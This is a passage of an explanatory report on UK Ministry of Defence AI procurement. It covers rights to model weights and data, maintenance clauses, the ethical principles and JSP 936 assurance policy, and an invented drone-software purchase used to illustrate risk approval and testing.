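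The omission limits what the ministry can do with a model it has bought. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine what it does. If the ministry has rights to the program but not the weights, it cannot run the trained model. If it also has the weights but not the training data, it can run the model but will struggle to find out why it makes mistakes or to have another firm retrain it. JSP 936, the binding policy on AI, tells project teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models, but the standard conditions do not oblige suppliers to provide it. They also do not specify when a supplier must retrain a model or who pays.

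Some of the agency's AI contracts may include these rights despite the gap in the standard conditions, because project teams can negotiate their own terms. But in 2022 the ministry promised to "ensure" that AI programmes had suitable intellectual property strategies, and without a standard clause, securing these rights depends on each team knowing what to ask for.

The suppliers' trade body ADS argues that onerous terms on intellectual property, cyber security and liability already deter smaller firms, and says it is unclear whether the ministry intends to modernise them. A young AI company's model may be its only valuable asset, so a demand for the model's weights could drive the company away. Commercial X has written shorter terms for small businesses and simple purchases, but one of its short-form contracts, the Ministry of Defence's *FPV Tranche 2 Kits & Ancillaries* for drone kits, runs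 to 49 pages.

Cooke's brief tries to meet both concerns. She recommends separate standard clauses for each type of AI asset, with the ministry taking only the rights that the mission needs, and a review of how existing terms affect firms that live off their intellectual property. The Defence Commercial Function, which covers procurement across the ministry, would draft them. For larger contracts she adds:

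- escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights and training data in case the supplier fails or refuses access;
- a right for the ministry to step in, and a successor named in advance;
- a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or substantially changes the service;
- tools and documents for moving the model to another provider;
- disclosure of the outside models and components in the product, and of the countries where it runs.

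The case for escrow is strong in this market. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the Defence Committee's inquiry that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups lasted four years, less time than many pieces of military equipment spend in development. Escrow would at least give another firm material to work from if a supplier closed, though it would not replace the people who understood the model.

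Under Cooke's plan, Defence Equipment and Support would require suppliers in the three-month lane to provide evidence of safety and performance at every stage, in proportion to the risk. Its contracts would include a quicker approval route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same task, so that only larger changes required full requalification. Every AI contract would also include a maintenance clause with a protected budget for monitoring, evaluation and retraining. The Defence AI Centre would supply most of the technical definitions. Contracts would also list the events that trigger a decision on retraining, such as falling accuracy or incident reports from users.

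Funded maintenance is probably the most valuable of these proposals and the hardest to deliver. Programmes under financial pressure tend to cut future upkeep first, though the new single investment budget could make upkeep easier to protect if the group's leaders choose to do so. It is less clear who would carry out some of the other tasks, because Cooke assigns them to the Future Capability Group, which was by then part of UK Defence Innovation. The ministry does not appear to have responded publicly to the brief by early December 2026.

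### AI-ready equipment and open architectures

In 2022 the ministry promised to explore making AI readiness compulsory for equipment programmes. No such requirement has come to light. The main targets of the later procurement reforms concern time, and the reforms do not oblige programmes to pay for spare computing power, electricity or cooling. The Army's framework buys computing for use at the front line, but as a separate service rather than as a design requirement for vehicles. The one-year target for upgrades makes this gap a bigger problem, because a sensor delivered within a year is of little use if the vehicle lacks the power to run it.

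The promise to champion open architectures has got further. The first stage of the Digital Decision Accelerators competition included a scored question on "Open and Modular Architecture", worth 10 per cent of the marks, so openness helped determine which suppliers reached the next stage. This is weaker than a contract term, because a bidder with a closed system could make up the points elsewhere unless the ministry also set a minimum mark for that question. The example also comes from the ASGARD team, so it does not establish that the agency's own contracts require open interfaces.

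A more direct example came on 2 December 2026, when the government announced a £3.1 million contract for Sovereign Harness, a project by the British company Arondite. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Sovereign Harness will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Arondite will build it as an extension of Cobalt, its software for running missions, which the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use.

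The buyer was Sovereign AI, a government programme that supports British AI companies, rather than Defence Equipment and Support or Commercial X. It bought through a £180 million scheme to make the state an early customer for these companies' products. The Ministry of Defence will use the result as part of its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The contract pays for development, so the forces do not yet have the new capability. The scheme lets companies keep the intellectual property they create, so the ministry could be free to choose its models but still depend on Arondite for the software that connects them, unless it also secures the right to have another firm maintain that software.

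## Ethical principles and assurance in purchasing

Buyers have to decide whether software is fit to use. The rules for that decision are based on five ethical principles in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy that accompanied the AI strategy. In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, which turns the principles into requirements. Head office is responsible for both documents, and Defence Equipment and Support's project teams have to apply them.

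### The five principles

To develop the principles, the ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). The centre had identified three pieces of work, according to RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022): writing the principles, creating an ethics advisory panel, and applying the principles to all the ministry's AI. By June 2022 the ministry had done the first two. Applying the principles depends heavily on buyers, who can demand changes before the ministry pays for a product.

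The principles cover everything from office software to weapons. JSP 936 later spelled out what they mean for a project team.

| Principle | What the 2022 policy requires | What a buyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life | Identify everyone it could affect, including civilians and targets |
| Responsibility | Establish which people answer for the system and how they control it | Name who is responsible for each part, from development to use |
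| Understanding | Make sure the relevant people understand the system and its outputs | Work out what each group needs to know, and design for it |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Act early to reduce unexpected bias or harm | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and monitor any harm |
| Reliability | Demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Set performance targets and test against them |

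These aims can conflict, and the ministry expects teams to use judgement to balance them. It also accepts that it may not be possible to explain why a machine learning system reached a particular decision. In such cases it relies on testing to establish the system's performance and risks, so good evidence of reliability matters more when a system is poorly understood.

### From principles to binding policy

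For two years the ministry had few procedures for applying the principles. In August 2023 Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that the ministry's ethical guidelines for staff were still drafts. The campaign group had obtained ethics panel minutes that recorded "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". By May 2024 the ministry had issued JSP 936 internally, and its organisations were nominating senior officers for AI ethics, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

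The public edition followed six months later as the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all MOD staff throughout a system's life and lists project and delivery teams among those it particularly concerns. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It does not bind suppliers directly, so buyers have to pass the requirements on through contracts.

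Although JSP 936 was already binding, the ministry concedes in a cover note that the policy is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It says that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. The ministry intended to write a second part, with detailed guidance, during 2024. Meanwhile, staff had provisional versions of a risk framework, a set of assurance questions and a template "model card", which records what a model does and where it fails.

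The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does its job, so the same idea could pass or fail depending on the team's choices. This approach allows for new technology but gives buyers no simple test for rejecting a product at the start.

### An invented purchase

Suppose a team at Defence Equipment and Support is buying software that picks out armoured vehicles in video from an Army drone. The drone carries a small warhead, and a soldier approves each strike. This example is invented, but the steps come from Ministry of Defence policy.

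The team starts by taking legal advice and assessing the ethical risks. It also identifies the agency's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who is accountable for the agency's governance of AI. The team lists everyone the software could affect: the soldier at the controls, friendly troops, nearby civilians and the people in the vehicles. For each group, it considers what could go wrong, such as the software mistaking a tractor for an armoured car. If the Army later wants to use the drone in towns, the team has to repeat the assessment.

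Next, the team combines the likelihood and impact of the risks into one of five ratings, which determines who must approve the project. The agency can approve Minor and Moderate projects itself. Major projects go to a ministry-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. Severe and Critical projects, even those for cheap software, go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

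The rating covers residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Both the rating and the choice of who approves the project therefore depend on the team's assumptions about its safeguards. Our invented team might expect the soldier to catch the software's mistakes, rate the project Moderate and keep the decision inside the agency. But if tired soldiers accept whatever the software highlights, the true risk is higher and the wrong person has approved the project.

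Because the software helps to direct a weapon, it also counts as "AI in kinetic effects", which the ministry gives special attention, along with novel and contentious uses. If the ethical risk is high enough to need ownership at the top of the ministry, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and notify the Defence AI Centre. On that wording, a connection to a weapon does not trigger a referral by itself, so a project whose risk is rated too low could bypass this check too.

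The team must also define the software's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work, such as daylight, open country, a range of heights and a list of vehicle types. Limits on where, when or how the software operates make the risk easier to estimate. Tests must show that the software performs well enough across those conditions, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them. In thick fog, for example, it might stop labelling targets and alert the soldier.

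Testing requires three sets of data. The developers train the model on one set of images and use another to check when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the third, called verification data, to check the result. If all the images came from the same few flights, the software could score well by recognising the fields instead of the vehicles. The ministry requires keeping the sets separate, but only recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible.

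The supplier must provide evidence as well as software. For a safety-related product, the team must require proof that the firm has the right people, processes and experience. It also needs to know where all the training and test data came from, and what grounds there are for trusting any outside or open-source components. If the evidence is inadequate, the agency may have to arrange extra testing of its own. These duties help enforce the strategy's expectations of suppliers.

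If the software remains too hard to assure, the team must not adopt it. Where AI replaces human judgement, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable. This approach is sensible for sorting maintenance records but hard to apply to a drone strike, where one error can kill a civilian.

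Finally, the agency hands the software over to the Army. The agency's RAISO must ensure that the Army has people accountable for it, and the Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. From then on, someone must monitor the software's performance and check that conditions still match the ones it was designed for. If it behaves unacceptably, the Army must stop using it until the right people have reviewed it. If a supplier retrains it, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose one skill while gaining another.

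A real, current purchase resembles the invented one, though Defence Equipment and Support is not named in it. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), a tender notice from September, opened a competition for software that detects military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce sponsors it, and suppliers enter through Commercial X's Dynamic Market. The ministry planned two stages of tests and joint development by the end of October, with a third in early 2027. It will judge suppliers on how their models perform rather than on written proposals alone. That should produce better evidence, but the notice includes no ethical risk rating and does not identify who will approve the result.

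### What the senior officers reported

Seventeen MOD organisations, including Defence Equipment and Support, had nominated a RAISO by October 2025, when the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised their first year. RAISOs set up governance, oversee training and make sure staff know where to take a serious concern. They do not test or certify systems. Each organisation must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

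The ministry quotes the agency on the difficulty of acquiring, managing, assuring and integrating AI across "a broad spectrum of equipment and business applications". The agency warns against understating that challenge and believes success could make it a world leader. These remarks are candid but general. The agency's own statement is unpublished, so outsiders do not know how many AI projects it has, how it rated them or whether it has rejected any on ethical grounds.

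All the organisations said their biggest problem was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. In some, technical experts support the RAISO on top of their normal jobs. The ministry says this has worked for selected projects but that larger organisations will need dedicated teams. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI.

The organisations also saw a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. The Ministry of Defence encourages RAISOs to develop such terms with commercial teams, which suggests that a year after JSP 936 came out, each team was still largely working out for itself how to write the policy into contracts. Some suppliers took ethics, law and safety seriously from the outset, but suppliers' uneven ability complicated delivery. Where an organisation lacked the experience to judge suppliers, the ministry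 saw a risk of duplicated work, frustrated suppliers and tools that nobody wanted to use.

All this evidence comes from the ministry's self-assessment. The ministry calls its progress "formative", which seems fair. It also concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity in its organisations, which readers cannot check without the underlying statements. The findings do not link weaknesses to particular organisations, so they do not show whether the agency's contract terms or staffing are better or worse than average. The published text also urges the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations" but does not list them.

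### The promised testing and certification framework

Under the 2022 strategy, the agency and three other bodies were to create a framework, parts of which now exist. Head office set out the overall policy in JSP 936, which the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Defence AI Centre manage together.

The centre also has an AI Assurance Framework, which helps teams put the policy into practice. According to CSIS, it consists of a model card template, a risk assessment based on the five ratings and guidance on assurance questions. Teams across defence now use the model card, but each card describes one product in its own terms, so buyers still lack a common vocabulary for comparing suppliers.

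The centre worked with the British company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund to build the AI Model Arena for testing AI models. The Ministry of Defence announced the pilot in *Launching the AI Model Arena* in November 2025. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements based partly on JSP 936. The Royal Navy had already worked with Advai and a Home Office unit to test rival models side by side. The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence* (2026), an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

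The Arena helps the ministry choose promising models early. More thorough tests are supposed to follow before anyone deploys them, so a good result in the Arena does not certify that a model is safe. CSIS found that the Arena had no permanent footing, no published forward plan for suppliers and no set process for using its results in checks on systems in service. Without such a process, the Army could find that its drone software was missing more vehicles than it used to and have no agreed baseline from the original tests for comparison.

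Certification and regulation have made less visible progress. In 2022 the ministry said the Defence Safety Authority, which shares responsibility for the framework, would examine how to assure AI in future. But the public edition of JSP 936 cites no AI-specific regulation from the authority. Teams rely on existing safety standards, and the main software standard covers machine learning but no other kind of AI. NATO is developing its own certification standard for responsible AI, with British support.

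Defence Equipment and Support's contribution is hard to identify. The agency helped to found the Defence AI Centre, so its staff may have worked on the assurance framework. The ministry's 2025 report describes the development of assurance methods as a joint effort by many organisations, but does not specify what each one did. The announcement of the Arena does not mention the agency. CSIS recommends that the agency make sure its programmes use the Arena's evidence in contracts and throughout a system's life. On the public record, the Defence AI Centre and head office built most of what exists.

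### Critics and the ministry's replies

Some of the earliest criticism came from people who had commented on drafts of the strategy. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, an article for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a week after the strategy, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed the promise of new testing methods. But they warned that existing safety rules would often not be enough for modern AI, and that pressure to adopt it "at pace" could lead the ministry to deploy systems too early. They also wanted the ministry to set some red lines in advance.

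The ministry did not publish a direct reply, but JSP 936 addresses part of the criticism. It adds checks on data, changes in behaviour and conditions outside the design to the existing safety system. It does not set the red lines that the group wanted, beyond the general requirement for meaningful human control.

In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems made a similar point about testing, asking for dedicated standards for autonomous weapons that covered data quality, human interaction and resilience. The Ministry of Defence agreed in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that testing must be rigorous, but promised only to review its current standards and update them where necessary. JSP 936 later covered much of the committee's list, though for AI in general rather than autonomous weapons specifically.

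The committee also wanted a group of experienced executives to overhaul how the ministry buys AI, and regular independent audits of systems in use. The ministry pointed to Commercial X and said it would examine options for outside expertise, possibly including an independent body. It did not respond to the request for audits, which would have tested the agency's assumptions about residual risk against what happened in the field.

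The committee and the ministry disagreed most sharply over definitions. The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further human intervention. The ministry refused to adopt any official definition because it feared that campaigners would use one as the basis for a ban, which could cover a weapon for what it might do even if its controls prevented it from doing so. This is a coherent argument against a treaty based on the committee's wording. But the ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop them, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the term covers.

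The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy is similarly flexible about human control, which people can exercise by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to react. The policy would not automatically rule out a version of the invented drone that attacked any armoured vehicle it found within a set area and time. Whether those limits gave people enough control would depend on the case, including a legal review of the new weapon. The Lords committee wanted thresholds for repeating such reviews when a weapon's software changes. The ministry agreed to repeat them after "material changes" but did not say how large a change would have to be.

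The committee found that the ministry was less transparent than it claimed and asked it to publish the ethics panel's minutes and membership. The ministry accepted that it had "more to do" and has since published minutes. The panel had met ten times by October 2025. It remains advisory, and its chair, the second permanent secretary, also approves the riskiest projects and receives the annual assurance statements. Whittlestone and colleagues had recommended a clearer separation between those who manage risks, those who oversee them and those who check independently. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects.

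*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, October 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticised secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, November 2026) added that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. The ministry says it always keeps meaningful human control and complies with international law. Its 2025 report on RAISOs describes understanding civilian harm as a foundation of British policy, but does not cover the wider effects of AI. If Overton is right about the records, the ministry will struggle to apply its fourth principle in combat, because neither the Army nor the agency could tell whether a targeting system was harming more civilians than the tests predicted.
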